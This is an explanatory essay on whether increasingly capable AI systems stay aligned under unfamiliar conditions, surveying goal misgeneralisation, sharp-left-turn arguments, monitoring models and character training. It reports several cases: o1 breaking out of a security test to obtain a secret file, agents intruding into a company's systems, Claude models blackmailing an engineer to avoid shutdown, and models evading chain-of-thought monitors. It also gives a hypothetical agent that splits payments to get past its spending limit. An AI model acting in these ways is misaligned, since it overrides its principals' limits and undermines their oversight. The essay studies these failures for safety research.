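# Can an increasingly capable AI system stay stable under conditions it was not designed for?

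## What it means for an AI system to stay stable in unfamiliar conditions

Developers train an AI system on one set of situations, test it on a second and release it into a third, which nobody can fully describe in advance. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The developer trained the agent's underlying model on text, code and practice tasks, and the company tested the agent on last year's invoices. This year, the agent has to handle a supplier whose paperwork is unlike any of last year's, a newly bought banking tool, and a request from another firm's agent to send payment to a different account. The agent may be far better at office work than the system it replaced, but that doesn't guarantee it will act as the company intended in cases that neither the company nor the developer prepared it for.

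Capability and stability are easily confused. Capability is what a system can accomplish when it tries, whatever its goal. A system is stable if it keeps behaving as intended when conditions change, so one that remains skilled but stops behaving as intended has not stayed stable.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Such a system learns its behaviour through training; engineers do not write it line by line. Its core is a neural network, made up of many simple, connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of these connections when the network makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised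 chips. During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text. The result is a base model, which holds a broad range of information but is not specialised for any particular task.

In post-training, developers may train the model further on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises the rest. The reward sometimes follows human preferences. For mathematics or code, it can come from checking whether the answer is correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. This process establishes how the model behaves on the tests, but not how it behaves in other conditions.

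A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The model plans a step, uses a tool, reads the result and plans the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as capable of perception, planning, memory and execution. Some models, called long-horizon models, are trained to work on their own for hours, days or longer.

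Development also continues after release, as developers fine-tune models in use and connect them to new sources of facts. The *Singapore Consensus* points out that existing standards assume fairly clean boundaries between building a system, validating it and using it, but the properties that matter for risk are not confined to any one of these stages. It concludes that testing before deployment is not enough to predict how an agent will behave when it runs.

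### Where unfamiliar conditions come in

A distribution shift is a difference between the range of inputs a model sees in training and the range it sees in use. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) expect models to meet various shifts over their lifetime. They add that a model can behave badly under a shift without being deceptive, simply because it learned something slightly different from what its developers intended.

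Training searches among many possible settings of a network for one that scores well on the training data, *D*<sub>train</sub>. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a problem can arise whenever two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both do well on *D*<sub>train</sub> but behave differently on the test data, *D*<sub>test</sub>. Since the training score can't separate the two, which one training produces depends on the biases of the network and the algorithm towards some solutions over others, and partly on luck, such as the random numbers the network started from.

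The best-known way for an AI system to end up in unfamiliar conditions is to receive new kinds of input. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns. In each example, the user was asked for the unknown values before the sum was computed. When the researchers then gave Gopher sums with no unknowns, it still produced questions such as "What's 6?" before answering, following the pattern in all ten examples.

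Longer tasks can lead to situations that short ones never reach. In a small grid game by the same researchers, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step games and then tested it on 200-step games. In the longer games, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games had already experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

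Other agents change the conditions too. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and kept losing points, even though it could observe its losses.

New tools let an AI system affect more things, so a harmless habit can become harmful. Deleting duplicates does no harm in a spreadsheet but may do a great deal in a payments system. Updates change the system itself, so any tests people ran before an update were on a version that is no longer in use.

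A system's own growing ability can also put it in unfamiliar conditions, and this case matters most for the question at hand. Shah and colleagues had an agent learn continuously to chop trees in a world where trees grow back faster the more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible both required it to get better at chopping. Once it was good at chopping, it usually felled every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where trees could not regrow from zero, it wiped them out permanently. The agent's own skill, rather than any outside change to the world, led to the conditions in which the two goals required different behavior.

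### Stability, robustness and graceful extensibility

Engineers had terms for holding up under disturbance long before language models existed, and the terms don't all mean the same thing. Woods (2015), a systems engineer at Ohio State University, identified four uses of "resilience" and distinguished robustness from what he named graceful extensibility. Robustness is the capacity to withstand the disturbances that the designers had in mind, so a robust system can still fail badly under any other. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) quotes Jean Carlson and John Doyle on systems that are "robust to perturbations they were designed to handle, yet fragile to unexpected perturbations".

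Woods (2016) argues in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that every system performs well only within a certain range of conditions, because its resources are finite and its surroundings vary. When events push it outside that range, a brittle system collapses, while a gracefully extensible one brings in new resources, responses, relationships and priorities and keeps working in conditions it wasn't set up for. His example is an emergency room that reorganises itself after a mass-casualty event. The capacity to adapt this way has to exist before the surprise, and in the organisations Woods studies it comes largely from people who adapt outside the standard plan.

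Neither robustness nor graceful extensibility is quite the same as stability. Robustness covers only foreseen disturbances. Graceful extensibility covers unforeseen ones, but it rests on the assumption that the system keeps serving its purpose as it adapts. That assumption is fair for nurses who improvise beds in a corridor, but uncertain for a trained agent. If the payments agent lacks a permission and finds another route to the bank, it has extended its performance past a boundary, but whether it has stayed stable depends on whether the company would have wanted it to take that route.

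Alignment, the match between what a system tries to do and what its developers and users intend, is closer to stability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. But an observer can check the match only under some conditions, and stability depends on whether the system still behaves well when those conditions change. Stability also requires some competence, since an agent that tries to do the right thing can still cause harm through mistakes.

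### When ability and conduct come apart

A change of conditions can damage a system's ability, its conduct, both or neither. Give the payments agent an invoice in a format it has never met:

- It works out the format and pays the right sum to the right supplier. Ability and intended conduct have both survived.
- It can't read the format, so it stops and leaves the invoice for a person. Its ability has failed, harmlessly.
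- It misreads the format and sends ten times the sum to the wrong account. Ability and conduct have both failed, and the company has had an accident.
- It reads the format without difficulty, finds that the sum exceeds its spending limit, and splits the payment in two so that both halves go through. Its ability has survived and its conduct has failed.

Splitting the payment is hard to recognise as a failure because it looks like good work. This kind of failure can also do more harm than incompetence. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck in one place. Doing nothing in that game usually scores 0 or 1, while skilfully following the misleading partner took the score well below zero.

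The standard example of an AI system acting skilfully but not as intended comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, an arcade-style video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran the course skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, where the coin used to be.

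The reward was correct, but in the training levels going right earned the same points as getting the coin, and it seems to be easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues checked what the agent was heading for by making the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic, a second network that estimates during training how promising each position is, gave its highest values to positions just at the wall. The two parts of the system had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

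Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is a small change, but developers have to know that the coin's position needs to vary. Training on more levels without that variation was not enough. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained its standard agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin on the right, and the agent collected moved coins only slightly more often than a baseline of 55.5%. Better dodging of monsters and lava could explain the difference. (An agent can run into a coin by accident, so raw success rates overstate how often it pursues the coin.) A different agent in the same paper, which kept learning on the changed levels without any reward information there, did generalise to the coin. These experiments with small networks in a simple game show that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended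 goal, but they provide no estimate of how often language-model agents go wrong in this way.

Langosco and colleagues also defined the failure formally. For the path τ that a system follows in the changed environment, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is the probability of that path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward, and *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) is its probability if it came from a device with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation, the technical name for what the CoinRun agent did, occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward but *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is greater than *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) on average. The researchers computed both in a tiny grid world, because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a system that reached its target wherever the target lay, 0.9999 for one that walked to where the target used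 to be, and 0.0674 for one that got stuck.

By that measure, success looks the same as skilful pursuit of the wrong goal, and only someone who knows what the designers intended can tell them apart. The CoinRun agent was stable in the everyday sense, because it headed for the same destination in level after level, but that destination was the wrong one. This is why the definition has to include the word "intended".

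More capability does not obviously fix this. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans with two learned parts, a model of how the world responds to its actions and a model of how good each outcome is. A better model of the world should help the system make fewer mistakes in new situations. But if its model of what is good is biased, the same improvement makes it better at planning for the wrong goal.

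### Four views and the facts that divide them

People disagree about what to expect as AI systems grow more capable. Some think capability grows faster than people's ability to predict and control it, partly because capabilities carry over to new situations more readily than alignment does. Others think developers can build in stability before a system meets unexpected conditions. A third group relies on oversight, in which people or other AI systems monitor a system's conduct and correct it as it goes. Still others hold that a system can be stable only through its relationships with other agents, people and institutions, such as mutual dependence or answerability. A developer could act on several of these views at once, but they differ on what to rely on when the other approaches fail.

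Much of the disagreement is over three factual questions. The first is how complex systems break down. An overseer has time to step in if trouble builds slowly, but may not if the system is tightly coupled, meaning that its parts affect one another so fast that there is little slack. The second is whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar conditions and whether tests can show this beforehand, which is harder if a model can recognise that it is being tested. The third is whether more capable systems fail consistently or erratically. Researchers have begun to measure this as error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. If a system goes wrong the same way every time, as the CoinRun agent did, people who notice the pattern can look for its cause. Failures that differ on each attempt are more like industrial accidents and call for different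 precautions.

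## The view that capability outruns control and prediction

People who hold this view need not think that today's AI systems are already beyond control. They expect that as systems become more capable, the methods that kept earlier ones in line will fail, and that developers may not find out until it has happened. The argument runs as follows:

1. The capability of AI systems is growing fast.
2. Ability carries over widely to new situations, because accurate beliefs and workable plans pay off everywhere.
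3. Nothing comparable pulls a system's conduct back to what its developers intended.
4. People's understanding of these systems, and their means of correcting them, improve more slowly than capability does.
5. So at some level of capability, safeguards that used to work stop working.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Slow correction would matter less if good conduct carried over to new conditions by itself, and if correction kept pace, developers could repair whatever failed to carry over.

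### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) gives the best-known form of the argument. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that some team will eventually train an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He predicts that its alignment will turn out at the same moment to have been shallow, and he calls this a "sharp left turn". It doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

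His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors with higher inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those who passed on more of their genes. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which led them to reproduce well enough at the time, but no desire for genetic fitness as such. Their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but they still did not pursue it, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

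Soares also imagines this happening at a company, where a team called OpenMind trains its systems in games and simulations. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from play, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything works, and the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes capable far outside its training environments. Its training against wishful thinking carries over but its training to accept shutdown does not, because wishful thinking and being switched off both get in the way of almost any goal.

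The story relies on a claim about feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares's, wrote that "when you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and that there is no such correction for goals that merely looked right in training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, gives two examples. In the first, a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with 2. If it then uses a logarithm to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and a smart model will track down the error because it interferes with the task. In the second, training meant to make a model kind also rewarded flattery, so the model ended up aiming partly to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this aim, but the aim doesn't cause any simulation to fail, and whether the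 model gets rid of it depends on its other aims.

A model that aimed to match its trainers' values would correct its own departures from them. According to the essay, developers would first have to instil that aim accurately, and training may select against it. A sincerely well-meaning AI would not tell its graders everything they wanted to hear, so it would score lower than an AI that did. Mistakes do less harm when developers train for ability. If they meant to train a model on weather data but used the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still gain knowledge.

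### Limited control, as MIRI and OpenAI's chief scientist describe it

In a memo for a wider audience, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, MIRI mainly argues that when a trained system goes wrong, developers can only patch it by trial and error. One of its examples is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. After xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk complained that changing the instructions had not been enough because the problem was in the underlying model.

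The Grok case shows how crude correction can be, but not that correction gets harder as capability rises. The memo's better example of that is OpenAI's o1 model, which was told to break into a server in a 2024 security test. A bug kept the server from starting, and a weaker model might have stopped there. The o1 model scanned its surroundings, got into the program that hosted the test, and started the server with instructions to hand over the secret file. It was capable enough to find a route that the testers had not thought to close. MIRI also cites Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which found higher rates of scheming in more capable models. However, much of the memo's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of its most alarming cases come from artificial scenarios built to put a model under pressure.

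Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a related case in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He separates two things that people call alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it can hold a set of high-level principles and generalise from them, so that it acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar or hostile. The payments agent that splits an invoice to get round its spending limit has goal alignment, because it is trying to pay the supplier, but it lacks value alignment.

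For Pachocki, "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment is generalization". Smarter systems work with higher-level concepts in settings further from their training, and they can fail to extend the values they learned to those settings. He describes two main ways of training for alignment and finds a weakness in each:

- Developers can reward a model for following a written specification. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, they kept to a rule against manipulating people and still took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.
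- Developers can draw on the decent conduct already present in the text a model learned from. Enough later training on very hard objectives can wear this away, as the model learns to bend well-meaning thoughts towards whatever achieves the goal.

Pachocki is less certain than Soares. He does not predict that alignment will collapse at one moment, and he thinks powerful aligned AI may be necessary to defend against dangerous AI. He argues that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, so developers have to rely on observation. He also argues that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He gives no figures for the internal results behind these claims.

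### How fast capability is growing

There is strong evidence that AI capability is growing fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizons it reports have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. METR later corrected recent values down by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time.

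METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the newest models. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and it says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with those tasks. This also slightly supports the fourth premise, since the people who measure capability are having trouble keeping up with it. Pachocki reports the same difficulty and adds that current training improves easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to quantify, which is a reason not to read too much into scores on clean, checkable tasks.

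Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks shows growth without a sudden jump. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newer flagship a score of 167. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year Epoch finds since September 2024.

The first premise requires only steady growth, but Soares's version also requires a point at which ability starts to generalise far more widely than before. He says that passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn could change his mind, but he doesn't name them and expects to recognise them when he sees them. He also concedes that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects. So a smooth index counts somewhat against a sudden jump, though it doesn't rule one out. It doesn't undermine the slower version of the argument, which requires only that capability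 keeps improving faster than correction.

### Is evolution a fair comparison?

If humans are the only example of a general intelligence arising from an optimising process, how much we can infer about AI from them depends on how closely AI training resembles evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the two hardly resemble each other.

Quintin Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because culture removed a bottleneck in passing on what they learned, and that their brains did not have to become suddenly better at generalising. Without culture, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes, which change slowly, carry over. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Culture allowed some of what each human generation learned to pass to the next.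 Even if only one part in 10,000 got through, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes.

AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over countless short-lived learners. To repeat what evolution did, Pope says, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the process that made it, and leave it unsupervised. He thinks nobody would do this, if only because it would waste so much computing power.

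Pope still allows that progress could be rapid if AI systems did AI research or sought out new training data for themselves. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to experiment on, and he expects alignment techniques mostly to keep working. Developers have since made some progress on the first route. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, although the company used its own models to rate the work.

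Pope goes further, saying that once the mechanism behind the human leap is clear, evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, and that sceptics don't apply it elsewhere. The objection seems right, since a car maker can learn a little from another company's crash even when the cause was different.

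Pope's argument seriously weakens the case for expecting a sudden jump, but it has less effect on the claim about feedback. The bridge simulation corrects a system that gets a logarithm wrong, but nothing similar corrects a system's tendency to flatter people. This difference doesn't depend on the analogy to evolution and contraception.

### The case that alignment generalises further

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, disputes the asymmetry itself. His starting point is a remark in a machine-learning paper that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains. (A reward model is a network that scores another model's outputs.) He thinks judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, for several reasons:

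- Reward models are often tiny additions on top of a large model and still work well. Language models also pick up a fairly robust grasp of human values from the text they learn from.
- A judge that is unsure can assume the worst and usually do fine. An agent that is unsure still has to find an action that works.
- In many areas of mathematics, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one.
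- People run into trouble mostly because they don't know what they want or can't get it, and seldom because they mistake a bad outcome for a good one.
- Children know what they want long before they can get it, even in situations new to them.

This is a good reply to the claim that a capable AI will fail to understand what people want, but Soares does not make that claim. He expects models to become good at moral questions and says in advance that this won't reassure him, because understanding a value is different from being moved by it. Humans, for example, understand genetic fitness without being moved by it. Millidge himself says he does not fully understand how developers would instil values in an agent. He also warns that an agent which optimises directly against a reward model may find bad outputs that score highly, especially when the agent is much more powerful than the reward model.

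Following the advice to assume the worst can also make a system less useful. A payments agent that treated every unfamiliar invoice as dangerous would be safe, but it would not do the job the company bought it for, which is to handle unfamiliar invoices. Commercial pressure therefore favors less caution. Judging a long plan in the real world is also very different from checking a proof, because some of the consequences may appear only after it is too late to object.

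### Byrnes's attempt to reconcile them

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn as brains do, tries to show that both sides are right under different conditions. He says that open-ended progress has three ingredients: generating new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating those so that later ideas can build on them. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside.

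When an agent runs this loop alone, it creates its own distribution shift by inventing options that did not exist during training. Similarly, the tree-chopping agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment chopped trees until it faced conditions it had not learned to handle. The agent's methods of inquiry still work in the new conditions, because they work in any orderly world, but its values are not guaranteed to.

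To avoid the problems with evolution, Byrnes replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. Ev gave them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food, and tested them in the Africa of the time. She then left them alone until today, when she returns to find ice cream, video games and contraception. Every drive she installed still works, yet the results would surprise her. Byrnes leaves open whether she would be pleased. Some writers think she should be, since humans have neither died out nor stopped having children. Byrnes concludes that careful design and testing did not let Ev predict what her creations would do once they could remake their surroundings.

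But AI developers, unlike Ev, can stay involved while an AI works and give their opinion on each new option as it appears, including options they could never have produced. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one. Byrnes agrees that alignment can extend further than capability with that kind of supervision. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the loop an AI runs without people, and whether its good motives survive many repetitions.

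Byrnes leans pessimistic because he expects developers to build systems that run the whole loop on their own. He argued that public models could not yet do this to any significant degree, since they did not keep and build on what they worked out. By September 2026, however, Pachocki was describing models that carry out research projects, and he expected them increasingly to drive their own development. It is less clear whether these models accumulate knowledge in Byrnes's sense, but his argument gives a practical test for any system, which is how far it can get before a person looks at what it has found.

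Byrnes's account is the most useful of these because it replaces a dispute about what always happens with a question about how people use the systems, which measurement can help answer. Experiments have begun to test directly how far good conduct carries over to new conditions, and their results matter more to the third premise than any analogy with apes or demigods.

### Whether correction can keep pace

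Correction is improving. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. According to figures from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, these monitors found deception in about 4.8% of real use for the o3 model and 1.6% for the later GPT-5.2 Thinking. In Anthropic's audits, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

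Someone can accept all this and still worry that alignment is improving more slowly than the stakes are rising. If the payments agent misbehaves a third as often but makes ten times as many payments, the company has more than three times as many bad payments, and each one does more harm if the payments are also larger.

The measurements also have problems. When Anthropic re-scored the same models with newer audits, the models' misbehaviour scores tended to rise, which suggests that the older audits had missed some misbehaviour. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chain of thought. Models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

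EleutherAI has tried to turn the race between capability and correction into equations. David Johnston, who led the work with substantial help from AI systems, models the labour that builds the next generation of AI. Some of it is cooperative, meaning that it supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. The rest is uncooperative: later and better audits would flag it, and it tends to reproduce itself in successors. The main variable is *q*<sub>u</sub>, the uncooperative share of AI labour. It changes according to

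*q*<sub>u</sub>′ = γ(*F*<sub>u</sub>/*F* − *q*<sub>u</sub>)

where *F*<sub>u</sub>/*F* is the uncooperative share of newly produced labour and γ is the speed at which new systems replace old ones. The equation has no calendar in it. Its clock is the growth of AI labour itself, so a fast and a slow take-off follow the same path at different speeds. New uncooperative labour comes from three sources:

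*F*<sub>u</sub> = (1 − *O*<sub>fix</sub>)(*k*<sub>cu</sub>*q*<sub>c</sub> + *k*<sub>hu</sub>*q*<sub>h</sub> + *k*<sub>uu</sub>*q*<sub>u</sub>)

Here *q*<sub>c</sub> is the cooperative share of AI labour and *q*<sub>h</sub> is human labour relative to AI labour. The coefficients *k*<sub>cu</sub> and *k*<sub>hu</sub> measure leakage, the rate at which well-meaning AI systems and people accidentally produce uncooperative systems. The coefficient *k*<sub>uu</sub> measures how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself. *O*<sub>fix</sub> is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have detected and fixed.

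There are two opposing feedback loops. Cooperative labour builds monitors, which raise *O*<sub>fix</sub> and keep the uncooperative share down. But uncooperative labour develops ways to evade those monitors, lowering *O*<sub>fix</sub> and letting more uncooperative labour through. Growing automation also creates new blind spots, even without any attempt to evade monitoring.

A calculation with Johnston's central values shows why the balance shifts. He assumes that the uncooperative share is 5% today, human labour is worth five times AI labour, both leakage rates are 0.062, *k*<sub>uu</sub> is 1 and *O*<sub>fix</sub> is 0.28. About 5% of new production is then uncooperative, so the share holds steady. Without human labour to dilute the uncooperative labour's ability to reproduce itself, and with everything else unchanged, about 8% of new production is uncooperative, so the share starts to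 rise.

In the full model the share climbs to about 25% and stays there. It passes 10%, which Johnston treats as the line for high risk, roughly 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour. When he draws the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, 35% of the resulting futures stay below the line. Several changes would each be enough to keep the central case there too:

| Quantity | Central estimate | What keeps the uncooperative share under 10% |
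|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour (*k*<sub>cu</sub>) | 0.062 | About half that |
| Self-reproduction of uncooperative labour (*k*<sub>uu</sub>) | 1 | Below 0.7 |
| Monitoring effort | Today's level | About 3 times as much |
| Rate at which developers fix known problems | Today's level | About 6 times as fast |

Monitoring AI systems for misbehaviour helps, though it cannot prove that all is well. Of the sampled futures in which observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour matches human labour, 60% turn out well, compared with 29% of those in which it is higher. But for every good future, there is a bad one in which the rate of observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good one's.

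These numbers are a weaker guide to the real world than their precision suggests. Johnston has no strong grounds for several of the values that matter most, including *k*<sub>uu</sub>. He also counts all of today's misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although most of it isn't. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. The model also keeps policy fixed, so nobody reacts when the warning signs get worse.

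Leakage also stays constant, which leaves out the sudden jump Soares predicts. Johnston examines such a jump separately by raising leakage to 0.9 to imitate *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which an AI system turns against its developers. Developers would then need a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring and fixing to hold uncooperative labour to just over 10%. New uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding, so observed misbehaviour rises before it falls, which could make a sharp left turn easier to spot than a slow decline.

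The model therefore supports a conditional version of the fourth premise. Correction can fall behind even while it improves. Whether it falls behind depends on small differences in quantities that nobody has measured well. The outcome also depends partly on people's choices, because investing more in monitoring can change it.

### What the halting problem does and doesn't rule out

Some people argue that control must fail no matter how much is invested in it. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) bases this argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

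No safety checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever cause harm. If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any harmless program *T* stops on an input *I*. We would write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. This program would cause harm if and only if *T* stops, so checking its safety would tell us whether *T* stops. But no procedure can determine that in every case.

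The proof is sound, but it concerns a procedure that has to work for every possible program. People who deploy AI only need to know about the system they are deploying, and they can refuse to run anything they can't verify. A checker that returns "safe" only when it has a proof, and "don't know" otherwise, is consistent with the theorem. Suppose the payments company routes every transfer through a short program that rejects any sum above a limit. An engineer can prove that this program never approves a transfer above the limit, whatever the AI agent requests, because its programmers designed it to be checked.

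The theorem also doesn't depend on capability. It applies to spreadsheet macros as much as to a superintelligence, so it can't show that control gets harder as AI improves. Soares doesn't rely on it, and calls the search for provable safety guarantees silly. The practical obstacles are more serious. Nobody has a complete definition of harm to give a checker, and a large neural network consists of billions of numbers set by a training process that isn't designed to make them checkable.

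## The view that stability can be built in by design

People who hold the design view treat stability as an engineering problem. They want to settle a system's internal properties before release so that it stays stable in whatever conditions it meets.

Supporters of this view point out that any outside safeguard can be absent when it matters. The payments agent may receive its strange invoice when no supervisor is awake, and handle it through a banking tool whose maker has never seen the company's rules. The agent's own dispositions are always present, because they produce its actions. People rely on each other's character in the same way. An honest bookkeeper doesn't need a separate rule against each new way to steal, and usually stays honest after changing jobs. If an AI system were honest in a similar way, growing capability might even help, since a more capable system would be better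 at working out what honesty requires in an unusual case. Pachocki's value alignment is a goal of this kind.

Designers disagree about what to build in. AI companies mostly try to train a character into the system. Other researchers want a mathematical proof of stability, or an architecture that gives a known reason to expect good behavior outside its training.

### Teaching principles and a character

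Up to its Claude 4 models, the AI company Anthropic taught good conduct largely through chat conversations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that when researchers put such models into fictional dilemmas as agents, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. The team considered whether other training had accidentally encouraged this. They concluded that it happened mainly because the training had hardly covered agents with tools, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

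Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a temptation very similar to the one in the test. This cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the answers so that the assistant also talked through its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, so the improvement seems to have come from the reasons it gave.

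Success on near-copies is weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions, though. Training on conversations in which a user, rather than the assistant, faces a dilemma and asks for advice gave a more telling result. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) reduced misconduct to around 1%, as much as about 85 million tokens of near-copies did, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

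Anthropic also teaches character through alignment midtraining, in which developers train a pretrained model on synthetic articles and stories about how an AI behaves and why, before post-training begins. Anthropic's documents discuss Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Together with stories about admirable AIs, these documents cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which specification their midtraining documents described.

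The method is sensitive to detail. When Kutasov and colleagues left out one step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. They don't fully understand why some of their techniques work, and they have no systematic evidence on how well the techniques will work as models grow.

### Why a character might carry over

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model has to learn to imitate the people and characters who produce text, including their aims and habits, in order to predict it. Post-training then selects and refines one such character, which they call the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

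This would explain how training a model to give advice could improve its own actions as an agent. In human writing, someone who talks a friend out of blackmail is seldom a blackmailer, so a model that learns to give such advice also acquires much of the adviser's aversion to blackmail. The same mechanism can spread bad traits. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced one such spread to internal features that represent a "misaligned persona".

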